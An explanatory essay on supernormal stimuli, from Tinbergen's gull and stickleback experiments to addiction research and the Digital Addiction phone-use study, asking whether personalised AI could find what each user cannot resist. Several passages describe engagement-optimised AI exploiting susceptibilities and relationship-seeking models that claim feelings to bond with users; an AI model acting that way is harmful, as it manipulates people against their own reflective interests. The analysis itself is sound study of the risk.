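# Individual Differences in Susceptibility to Superstimuli and Personalised AI Optimisation

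## What superstimuli are, and what it would mean for AI to personalise them

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. The textbook case is a bird that leaves its own egg to sit on a giant plaster one. Writers on human behaviour have since applied the term to sweets, pornography, video games and, more recently, AI companions. People differ in which of these they find hard to resist. Someone who can leave a box of chocolates open for a week may lose whole evenings to short videos.

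AI systems now choose much of what people see, and increasingly write or draw it too. Many personalise their output, using data about the individual user to shape it. The worry is that a system trained to hold attention will find what each user cannot easily resist. *By 2035, Supernormal Stimuli Engineered to Trigger Humans* (Watson, 2025) forecasts that such stimuli, along with AI companions tailored to each user, will reshape human experience within a decade. The idea of supernormal stimuli is much older than these systems and comes from the study of animal instinct.

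### Red bellies, red rods and plaster eggs

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen built models of animals and varied their features to find out which ones trigger instinctive reactions. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviews his tests on the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and drive other males out of their territories. His group put dead fish and crude models into more than 20 territories. The residents attacked red-bellied models much more intensely than silvery ones. Shape hardly mattered, and a lifelike fish without the red had little or no effect. Tinbergen called these decisive features sign stimuli and found that their effects add up. For example, a male grayling butterfly seldom chases a pale paper model that glides past, but painting the model dark makes a chase more likely, by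 about as much as making it flutter does.

When an animal responds to a few features of an object rather than to the whole, an artificial object that exaggerates those features can draw a stronger response than the natural one. The best-known example involves herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks hardly anything like a gull. They ran no statistics on the result, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) found the same effect in a related species. Those chicks gave the rod 20.9 pecks in 30 seconds and a model of the parent's head 10.4. The white rings accounted for most of the effect, followed by the red. When Ross-Smith added each of the rod's four features separately to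 an ordinary model head, the gains totalled 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5 by which the complete rod beat the head.

In her second experiment, where most of the models had at least three of the rod's features, the plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, so the rod's advantage seems to depend on what else the chick has been seeing. Pecking also peaked at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and was lower for rods of 10 or 12.

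Chicks do prefer a red bill spot, but Tinbergen's famous experiment did not show it. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, relates how ten Cate went back to the original data and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed this on having shown the red model too often, adjusted his figures, and in later years described an experiment he had never carried out. In work published in 2009, ten Cate's group carried out that experiment, showing every model equally often, and the chicks pecked most at red.

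The most quoted cases involve eggs. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, retells the story of an oystercatcher that ignored its own small speckled eggs in favour of a plaster egg as big as itself. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, also made giant and square ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony.

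Exaggeration does not work on every receiver, though. Biologists often cite the intense begging calls of cuckoo chicks as a natural superstimulus. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports an experiment that played these calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host. The parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less. Something is a superstimulus only for a particular nervous system, which is why individual differences matter.

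### From birds to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett did the most to apply the idea to humans. In the encyclopedia entry *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2016) defines a supernormal stimulus as one that sets off an instinctive reaction more strongly than the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. In her 2010 book, also titled *Supernormal Stimuli*, she argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah, and that people now create their own supernormal stimuli. Her examples include French fries, pornography, television and diatribes about menacing enemies.

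Of these examples, food has the strongest support, because its active ingredients are known and measurable. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017) repeats Steven Pinker's example of cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of ripe fruit with the fats of nuts and meat. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* notes that chocolate makers tune their recipes for maximal effect. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), rats preferred intense sweetness to cocaine, but the paper only speculates that sweet drinks overwhelm self-control in humans in the same way.

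The case of pornography relies more on analogy. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a 2015 review, draws on Tinbergen's egg experiments and Barrett's work to explain why some people cannot stop watching pornography, but this analogy is not a measurement of those people. Studies that have measured people have had serious limits. *Online Porn Addiction*, a 2019 review, found mostly small samples of heterosexual men, studied at a single point in time.

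The comparison is harder to make for television and war. A gull experiment counts pecks at a natural stimulus and an altered one, but it is hard to say what natural stimulus a television series should be compared with. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that researchers have not even agreed on what separates a superstimulus from an ordinary stimulus, or on whether seeking one is truly maladaptive.

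The possibility that a thing's appeal doesn't match its benefit still carries over. *Machine Love* (2023) simulates this with agents whose needs are modelled on Maslow's hierarchy. Some locations attract the agents more strongly while meeting their need for belonging more slowly, and the agents go there anyway. The designers programmed that preference, so the simulation defines the worry precisely but doesn't show that people behave this way.

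### Liking, wanting and compulsive use

The distinction between liking and wanting helps to show when a strong response to a superstimulus might become harmful. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually occur together, but not always. *Food Addiction* (2024) describes a familiar pattern in drug use, in which a person starts for the pleasure and later responds to urges triggered by cues, or takes the drug to escape withdrawal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) examines how relationship-seeking AI affects liking and wanting separately as exposure grows. These models express personality, claim to have feelings and show personal interest in the user in order to build a bond.

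Use is compulsive when it continues against the person's own intentions or despite harm, so heavy use is not necessarily compulsive. A 2026 study of young men, *Differential P3 reactivity to pornographic versus natural rewards as a neural marker*, lists the usual signs, including repeated failures to cut down and loss of interest in other rewarding activities. It puts problematic pornography use at 3 to 10 percent of men and 1 to 7 percent of women. Most users show no impairment, so pornography may be a superstimulus that most people can handle. Engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as watch time, clicks and message counts, does not by itself distinguish heavy users from compulsive ones.

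### Average pull, general susceptibility and match

Susceptibility, in what follows, means how strongly a stimulus draws a person in ways the person would not endorse on reflection. It comes in a general form, a tendency to be susceptible to many kinds of stimuli, and a specific form, an unusual response to one kind. The difference decides whether personalisation adds anything, and a small formula makes it exact:

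response = the stimulus's average pull + the person's general susceptibility + a match term for this person and this stimulus

Person $i$'s response to stimulus $j$ is $r_{ij} = a_j + g_i + m_{ij}$. The average pull $a_j$ is the mean response to that stimulus across everyone. The general term $g_i$ is the person's mean response across all the stimuli minus the whole group's mean. The match term $m_{ij}$ is the remainder.

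Suppose three people watch three clips, and someone records the minutes. The numbers are invented.

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

Clip A averages 8 minutes, clip B 7 and clip C 6. Each person averages 7 minutes overall, so nobody is more susceptible in general than anybody else and every $g_i$ is zero. Person 1's 12 minutes on clip A are 8 for the clip's average, 0 for general susceptibility and 4 for the match between person and clip. A system that must show everyone the same clip does best with A, for an average of 8 minutes. A system that can tailor shows each person a different clip and gets 12, 11 and 10 minutes, an average of 11. Tailoring gains 4 minutes per viewer from the match but loses an average of 1, because B and C have lower averages than A.

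Now take a different group.

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Person 1 watches clip A for twice as long as person 3, but every match term is zero and A is the best clip for everyone. Tailoring therefore gives the same 9-minute average as showing everyone A.

A person's $g_i$ is the same whichever clip the system shows, so it cannot affect the choice of clip. The average pull $a_j$ is highest for the same clip whoever is watching. Tailoring which content a person sees therefore gains only from the match term, and only if the match is large enough to change somebody's best clip. If everyone spent ten more minutes on clip A in the first table, the match terms would not change, but A would be the best clip for all three people and tailoring would gain nothing.

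The results from Ross-Smith's gull chicks looked more like the second table. When offered a choice of stripe widths, chicks that pecked fewer than 15 times in a trial and chicks that pecked more than 20 times had the same preference wherever there was a clear one. Whether this is also true of people is an open question.

A product could still be harmful if the match term were zero. In the second table, person 1 gets the largest dose with or without tailoring. AI can also be effective without the match term. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written advertisements that used general persuasion principles, such as appeals to authority, beat human-made ones by 18.2 percentage points, which is a gain in average pull. A system that also decides how often to send notifications, or to whom, can use general susceptibility as well.

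The minutes in the tables also measure a viewer's response whether or not the viewer would endorse it. Person 3 may just like the subject of clip C. Only the part of a match that the person would disown on reflection counts as a specific susceptibility, and watch times cannot show which part that is.

### When the worry would come true

The tables assume a fixed set of three clips. Selection means choosing among items that already exist, and generation means producing new ones for the user. Generated items could be much stronger stimuli than existing ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a program adjusted an image step by step to raise the response that a computer model of the brain predicts for an area specialised in faces. The predicted response to the finished image was about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face.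 Like the red rod, the image need not be mistaken for the real thing to produce a stronger response. However, this result concerns a model's prediction, not people's behaviour.

For personalised AI to find what each user cannot easily resist, four things have to hold together, and any of them can fail.

1. Specific susceptibilities exist. People must differ in which stimuli get past their own better judgement, and not only in how easily everything does. Otherwise the second table is the true picture.

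2. They show in the data. A weakness that leaves no trace in clicks, pauses or messages gives a system nothing to work with. On the other hand, the system does not have to recognise a weakness as such, since a pattern in watch time will do.

3. The available content can reach them. A catalogue may contain nothing that fits a rare susceptibility, and a generator may be unable to make it.

4. The objective rewards using them. The objective is the quantity that a system's developers train or tune it to make as large as possible. If that quantity is engagement, then an exploit, an output that gets the desired response by using a susceptibility and not by serving the person's interests, scores as well as an honest success that yields the same minutes. If the objective subtracts the time that users later regret, the same knowledge about the same person favours showing something else.

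## Why some people are more susceptible than others

Whether people have specific susceptibilities depends partly on how a stimulus becomes compelling to anyone. Most of the evidence comes from drug research, much of it on rats, because experimenters can control nearly everything a rat encounters. Unlike a video, cocaine acts chemically on the brain's reward system, so these results only suggest what might happen with screens.

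### How a cue acquires pull

A notification sound means nothing to someone who has never owned a phone. It gains its pull through learning, in which the chemical messenger dopamine plays a central part. When an animal gets an unexpected reward, its dopamine neurons fire. If a light regularly comes on just before the reward, the burst of dopamine gradually moves from the reward to the light. The usual explanation is that dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected. Let $V$ be the reward that the cue leads the animal to expect and $r$ the reward that arrives. Each trial then changes the expectation as follows:

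new $V = V + \alpha(r - V)$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while the surprise at the reward falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. Eventually the reward hardly surprises the animal, but the cue still does because the animal cannot predict when the cue will come.

The equation describes what an animal expects, but an animal can expect a reward without craving it. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the brain's reward regions never ate or drank on their own,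 but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, which showed that they liked sugar even though they did not want it. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine gives a cue "incentive salience", which makes the cue attract attention and trigger an urge to pursue the reward.

Their 1993 theory of addiction builds on this. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitisation, lasts for months or years after the person stops using the drug. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, the person wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more. Learning ties this extra wanting to particular cues and places, so it comes and goes. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

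In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and stable. People can also be unaware of the wanting. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their presses showed a preference that they could not report, and recommender systems also work from counts of this kind.

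In gambling-like conditions, too, a cue's pull does not match the reward it leads the animal to expect. Rats find a cue that brings a reward half the time more attractive than one that always does, although by the equation above its value should settle at half that of the reliable cue.

Other theories attribute addiction mainly to withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these contribute, but argue that people relapse long after withdrawal has passed, and that someone who must find money and a dealer every day is not acting merely out of habit. Researchers still dispute whether incentive-sensitization theory covers heroin and other opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does.

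### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

The theory applies only to "some people", and Robinson and Berridge list genes, sex, hormones and past trauma among the causes of the difference. Flagel, Clark and colleagues studied one such difference in rats in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011). They slid a lit lever into a rat's cage for eight seconds, withdrew it and dropped a food pellet into a tray. The rat got the pellet whatever it did. Each session had 25 trials, and training lasted up to 12 sessions.

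Some rats, called sign-trackers, began running to the lever and working at it. Others, called goal-trackers, went to the tray and waited. The researchers used two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in unfamiliar surroundings, because the high-activity line reliably produces sign-trackers and the low-activity line goal-trackers. Ten rats from each line learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both groups. The researchers then stopped the food and let the rats poke their noses into a port to make the lever appear for two seconds. Both groups did this, but the sign-trackers did it more.

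Dopamine recordings from five rats in each line showed a matching difference. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew over training and the response to the pellet shrank, as the prediction-error account requires. In goal-trackers, the response to the pellet did not shrink, although they had learned just as well. Rats from outside the breeding lines showed the same two patterns. The team also gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug before each of seven sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. That test showed that the goal-trackers had learned normally while on the drug, but the sign-trackers had not.

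Two animals can learn the same fact from the same cue, with only one coming to want the cue itself. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, sign-trackers kept approaching the cue even after the reward had lost its value. However, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that goal-tracking also depends on one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, so dopamine's role is less clear-cut than the 2011 results suggested.

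The evidence that sign-tracking predicts addiction is mixed. Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021), in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, scored 45 rats on the lever test and then gave them more than 40 sessions with cocaine. The scores did not correlate with addiction-like behaviour. The 17 clear sign-trackers put up with more electric shocks to get cocaine than the 8 clear goal-trackers, though those groups are small. Earlier studies found that sign-trackers work harder for cocaine, but most gave the rats much less of the drug, and in one long study the difference disappeared as use went on. A strong response to cues may matter more for starting to use a drug than for what happens after months of use.

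### How many of those exposed become addicted

Most animals and people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted to it. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats take cocaine for about three months, much longer than usual. They recorded whether each rat kept seeking cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it kept taking cocaine that came with a shock to the feet (*Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, Oxford University Press). According to the Sun Journal, 17 percent of the rats met all three criteria, and the lead researcher compared this with the roughly 15 percent of human cocaine users who become addicted.

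The match with humans means less than it seems to, because the share depends on where researchers set the cut-off. In *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a rat met a criterion if it scored in the top 40 percent of its group, and 8 of 43 rats met all three. About 3 rats would have done so by chance if the three behaviours were unrelated (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 6.4 percent), and 17 if they always occurred together. The more meaningful finding is therefore that the behaviours tend to occur in the same animals. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* used an algorithm instead of fixed cut-offs to group rats by their responses to shocks, and still found a distinct group of 18 percent.

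Of the 43 rats, the 8 that met every criterion had taken no more cocaine in total than a comparison group of 8 that met none. This matters for interpreting usage data, because total consumption alone could not have distinguished the two groups.

The share of animals that appear vulnerable can be larger when a drug is easier to get. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, de Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024) gave 567 genetically diverse rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over 14 sessions, and about 80 percent escalated their intake. Escalation is a lower bar than compulsive use, but the result makes it hard to treat "the vulnerable minority" as a fixed share of any population.

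The best-known human figures come from a large American survey. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), by Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, estimated how many users of four substances develop dependence, a clinical diagnosis centred on impaired control over use. The samples ranged from 2,259 cocaine users to 28,907 drinkers. Drug Policy Facts quotes the paper's ten-year figures.

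| Substance | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Time until half of the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

Ten years after first use, almost the same share of nicotine and cocaine users have become addicted. Over a lifetime, the share is three times as high for nicotine, probably in part because cigarettes are legal and sold everywhere, so people go on smoking for decades. The circumstances of use also matter. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4 percent of people who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use.

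### Inherited risk, and what Parkinson's drugs revealed

Researchers estimate how much of these differences is genetic by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes account for the extra resemblance. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Hypothetical correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, for example, would give 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

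In a 2005 review, David Goldman and colleagues estimated that the heritability of addiction ranges from about 0.4 for hallucinogens to 0.7 for cocaine. A heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70 percent of the variation in risk within the population studied, not 70 percent of any one person's addiction. The figure would change if the drug became easier or harder to get.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease is close to an experiment on the dopamine system. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many patients are treated with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 percent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit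 of sex.

The largest early survey, published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010, used a stricter standard and found fewer cases. It covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one of four problems (compulsive gambling, buying or sexual behaviour, or binge eating), compared with 6.9 percent of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. But the urges were new, and they fit the theory's claim that overstimulating the dopamine system increases wanting. Even so, most patients taking an agonist had none of the four problems.

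### Is susceptibility general or specific?

Tailoring what each person sees makes a difference only where susceptibility is specific, as the tables of clips showed. But much of the evidence on drugs suggests a general susceptibility. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues found that several predictors of dependence were common to all four substances. Twin studies can go further by testing whether one twin's dependence on one drug predicts the other twin's dependence on a different drug. In 2007 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues ran this test on nearly 5,000 twins in Virginia, covering five substances. The data fitted a model with one genetic factor for cannabis and cocaine and another for alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. The two factors had a correlation of 0.82, which means that the two groups of drugs shared much of their inherited risk. Nicotine and caffeine also had large genetic influences specific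 to each drug.

The genetic overlap between drugs and behaviours looks smaller. In a 2000 study of male twins, Wendy Slutske and colleagues found that the genes behind alcohol dependence explained only 12 to 20 percent of the genetic variation in the risk of problem gambling.

Weintraub's Parkinson's patients allow a rough check of the same question. Among them, 5.0 percent had a gambling problem, 5.7 percent a buying problem, 3.5 percent compulsive sexual behaviour and 4.3 percent binge eating. If the four had arisen independently, about 1.2 percent of patients would have had two or more. The actual figure was 3.9 percent, so the problems tend to occur in the same people. However, about seven in ten of the 13.6 percent with at least one problem had only one. Some factors seem to make a patient vulnerable in general, while others seem to affect which problem develops.

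An experiment described by Robinson and Berridge suggests what that something else might be. Researchers used light to stimulate rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever the animals encountered a particular target. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse. When the target was a rod that gave mild electric shocks, the rats kept returning to touch it, though nothing suggested that they enjoyed it. The brain circuit was the same each time, but the rats became fixed on whichever target was paired with the stimulation.

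The match between a person and a stimulus in the earlier formula can develop from what the person has encountered and the state they were in at the time. A system that selects what someone sees for years could therefore help create the specific susceptibility it then exploits. This is an inference from a very artificial procedure in rats and would need testing in people.

None of these studies compares stimuli as similar as two kinds of video. Someone could be no more vulnerable than average to drugs or gambling and still find true-crime clips unusually hard to stop watching. A recommender system would work with these finer differences, but the studies don't show how large they are.

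### Social media effects, one person at a time

Most research on social media compares averages over many people, but a 2020 study by Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person. They asked 63 adolescents in the Netherlands about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46 percent tended to feel better, 44 percent felt no different, and 10 percent felt worse.

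A larger study by the same group in 2021 followed 387 adolescents for three weeks and looked at self-esteem. The effect was zero or very small for 88 percent, positive for 4 percent and negative for 8 percent. These shares differ considerably from those in the first study, so they depend on the outcome and on what counts as an effect. But in both studies a minority did worse after use, which an average across all participants would have hidden.

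These results show that people respond differently, but not that a person's susceptibility is specific to one kind of stimulus. Each study measured only one broad activity. An adolescent whose mood drops after scrolling might react badly to all kinds of media or only to this one, and researchers would have to test the same person with several stimuli to find out. Feeling worse after scrolling also doesn't mean that a person is unable to stop.

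Research on short videos examines the inability to stop more directly, but with weaker methods. Zhan and Zhu (2025), in *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students*, reviewed 28 studies. Loneliness, stress, poor self-control, symptoms of attention deficit disorder and childhood abuse or neglect were all associated with more overuse. In one sample of 388 students, loneliness and overuse had a correlation of 0.51. The findings on sex and personality conflicted, which Zhan and Zhu attributed to overly similar samples and weak study designs.

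Most of the studies surveyed students only once, so they cannot show whether a trait led to overuse or followed from it. One study that surveyed 331 students twice found that overuse predicted later depression, but depression did not predict later overuse. Low mood may therefore be partly a result of overuse, even though it looks like a cause. The review covers factors related to the student, the student's family and motives, and the platform, but not which kinds of video hold which students' attention, so it is mainly evidence about general susceptibility.

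### Does "behavioural addiction" turn habits into illness?

Critics object that researchers change a few words in a questionnaire about drugs or smartphones and then claim to have found a new addiction. In *The Impact of Bullying Victimization on Short Video Addiction in Adolescents*, Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a smartphone scale and changed "mobile phone usage" to the use of short-video apps. With cut-offs of 31 points for boys and 33 for girls, they classified 281 of 1,269 middle school pupils (22 percent) as addicted. Similarly, Liam Satchell and colleagues (2020) reworded social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. Using the field's usual scoring rules, they classified 69 percent of their respondents as addicted to their friends.

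The American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 both classify gambling disorder as an addictive disorder. The ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, but neither manual includes overuse of short videos. In *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the usual signs of addiction. They found support for withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life, but not for tolerance, the need for ever larger amounts to get the same effect. In one survey, most teenagers watched for a steady three hours or so a day. The researchers therefore prefer the term "problematic use" to "addiction".

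Robinson and Berridge defend the concept of behavioural addiction with evidence from brain scans. Compulsive gamblers, some binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sex or pornography use react strongly to the relevant cues, in the same brain circuits as people addicted to drugs. Parkinson's patients who start gambling compulsively after a change of medication are stronger evidence still, because their behaviour is hard to dismiss as an ordinary hobby with a medical label.

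A related objection is that people who sometimes resist an urge are choosing freely when they give in. Robinson and Berridge answer that someone can be able to resist an urge on each occasion and still eventually give in. Suppose someone has a 99 percent chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A person who meets one temptation a week would face 100 in about two years, while a person whose phone delivers ten a day would face 100 in ten days.

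The defence applies to some people with severe problems. It does not justify a questionnaire that labels a fifth of a school as addicted, because such a scale can count enthusiasm as illness. People can also be susceptible without having a diagnosis. Someone who means to watch for ten minutes and regularly watches for two hours has a problem by their own standards, whether or not any diagnostic manual lists it. Economists' models of self-control start from this gap between plan and behaviour.

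## How compulsive use is measured in people's choices

Someone who watches videos for three hours a day may enjoy them, or may be watching more than they want to. To tell the difference, economists compare what people choose in advance with what they choose in the moment. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, describes an experiment with thirsty volunteers. When offered some juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60 percent took the juice now. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 percent chose the smaller, earlier drink. The extra wait was five minutes in both cases, but people minded it more when they could have had juice immediately.

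### Present bias, habit and self-knowledge

Economists call this pattern present bias. The usual model multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number β (beta) below 1 and leaves the value of the present unchanged. Suppose another half hour of video late in the evening would give someone pleasure worth 10 immediately and tiredness worth −12 the next day. On the day before, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so the model multiplies both by β.

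| | Planning the day before | Deciding on the night |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 7 − 8.4 = −1.4, plans to stop | 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, continues |
| β = 0.9 | 9 − 10.8 = −1.8, plans to stop | 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, stops |

Both people make the same plan and would enjoy the half hour equally, but only the first breaks the plan. With these numbers, anyone whose β is below 10/12, or about 0.83, will keep watching. If the half hour were worth 13, both people would plan to watch and then do so, which would be heavy use without conflict between plan and action.

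Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow. It isn't harmful in itself, since people also get into the habit of exercising. But when a person also has present bias, using something for longer than planned one evening makes them more likely to do the same the next evening.

People can also misjudge their own bias. Someone with a β of 0.7 who believes it is 0.9 expects to stop tomorrow night and sees no need for a lock on the phone. Someone who knows the true figure might pay for one. Many people are probably in between. They know that they overrun but not by how much, so they would want some kind of limit but still underestimate their future use.

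### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested these ideas on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

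To test for habit, the researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants and paid them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, compared with people who got no payment. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

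Participants learned of the payment three weeks before it began. Someone who took habit into account would have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. In the researchers' model, a fully forward-looking person would have cut about 16 minutes a day in advance. The actual cut averaged 5 minutes a day over the three weeks, and only 2 in the second half, when it should have been largest. Yet on surveys the same people correctly predicted that the payment's effect would outlast the payment, so they knew about the habit but did little to prepare for it.

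The other arm tested self-control. A randomly chosen 60 percent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone, and changes took effect only the next day. Some could postpone a limit when they reached it, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others could not. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent at some point set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and 78 percent still had them in the last three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. About half of that time moved to other apps, so total screen time fell by less.

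The researchers also asked people with the limits how much they would need to be paid to lose them for three weeks. The average was $4.20. About 58 percent would give up some money to keep the tool, and 20 percent would give up more than $10. But only 5 percent of those who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. The surveys had walked participants through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that just offering the tool would have had less effect.

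To test how well people could predict their own use, researchers reminded participants of their recent use, asked them to predict their use over the next three weeks and rewarded accurate answers. People who had neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. Most people's plans failed for some reason other than not knowing how much they used their phones.

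### Where the 31 percent comes from

The experiment's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, comes from a model fitted to its data. The model adds a "temptation" to the value of using an app now, instead of giving future consequences less weight. The two methods are equivalent in the example above, because a β of 0.7 takes 3.6 off tomorrow's cost, which has the same effect as adding 3.6 to tonight's pleasure.

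The limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. The model assumes this is the full effect of temptation before habit is added, which is cautious because many people postponed their limits. Its estimates imply that, in the long run, each minute of daily use creates enough habit to add 0.49 minutes, which in turn adds 0.24, and so on, for a total of about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of 153 minutes.

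Roughly half of the 31 percent estimate is an extrapolation. If habit worked as the model assumes, the limit tool's effect should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep up their limits, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16 percent reduction is the safer figure, although most of the other assumptions they tried gave estimates above 31 percent.

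In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems. They add that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020 and that their participants, whose average age was 34, included nobody under 18. They estimate that overuse costs Americans roughly $20 billion a year. Other estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can use a product more than they would like and still be better off with it.

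### How much people differed

The effect of self-control problems on use varies widely between people. According to the 2026 brief, these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In the first survey, 42 percent said they used their phone the right amount, while those who said they used it too much wanted to cut their use by 34 percent on average. Both treatments improved an index of survey answers about signs of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had scored high on addiction or on wanting to cut down.

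The researchers inferred each person's temptation from how tight a limit that person set. If someone overruns every night without realising it, and so sets no limit, their individual estimate is the same as that of someone with no problem.

The experiment also can't show whether susceptibility is general or specific. Participants wanted to cut Facebook the most, by 22 percent on average, and didn't want to cut email or maps, so some products cause more conflict than others. But Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open, not what was on the screen, so a person who lost 100 minutes a day might have been watching many different things or one kind of video over and over.

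### Which preference is right?

Someone who sets a limit at noon to stop watching at ten that night expects to want another episode when the time comes. The limit doesn't show which choice is better for them. At noon they don't feel the immediate pull, but they may not know how tiring the day will be, or may just be repeating what people are supposed to say about screens. Allcott and colleagues' model treats the advance choice as the true preference. Their 31 percent estimate therefore measures use beyond what people would have planned, and it measures harm only if those plans were good.

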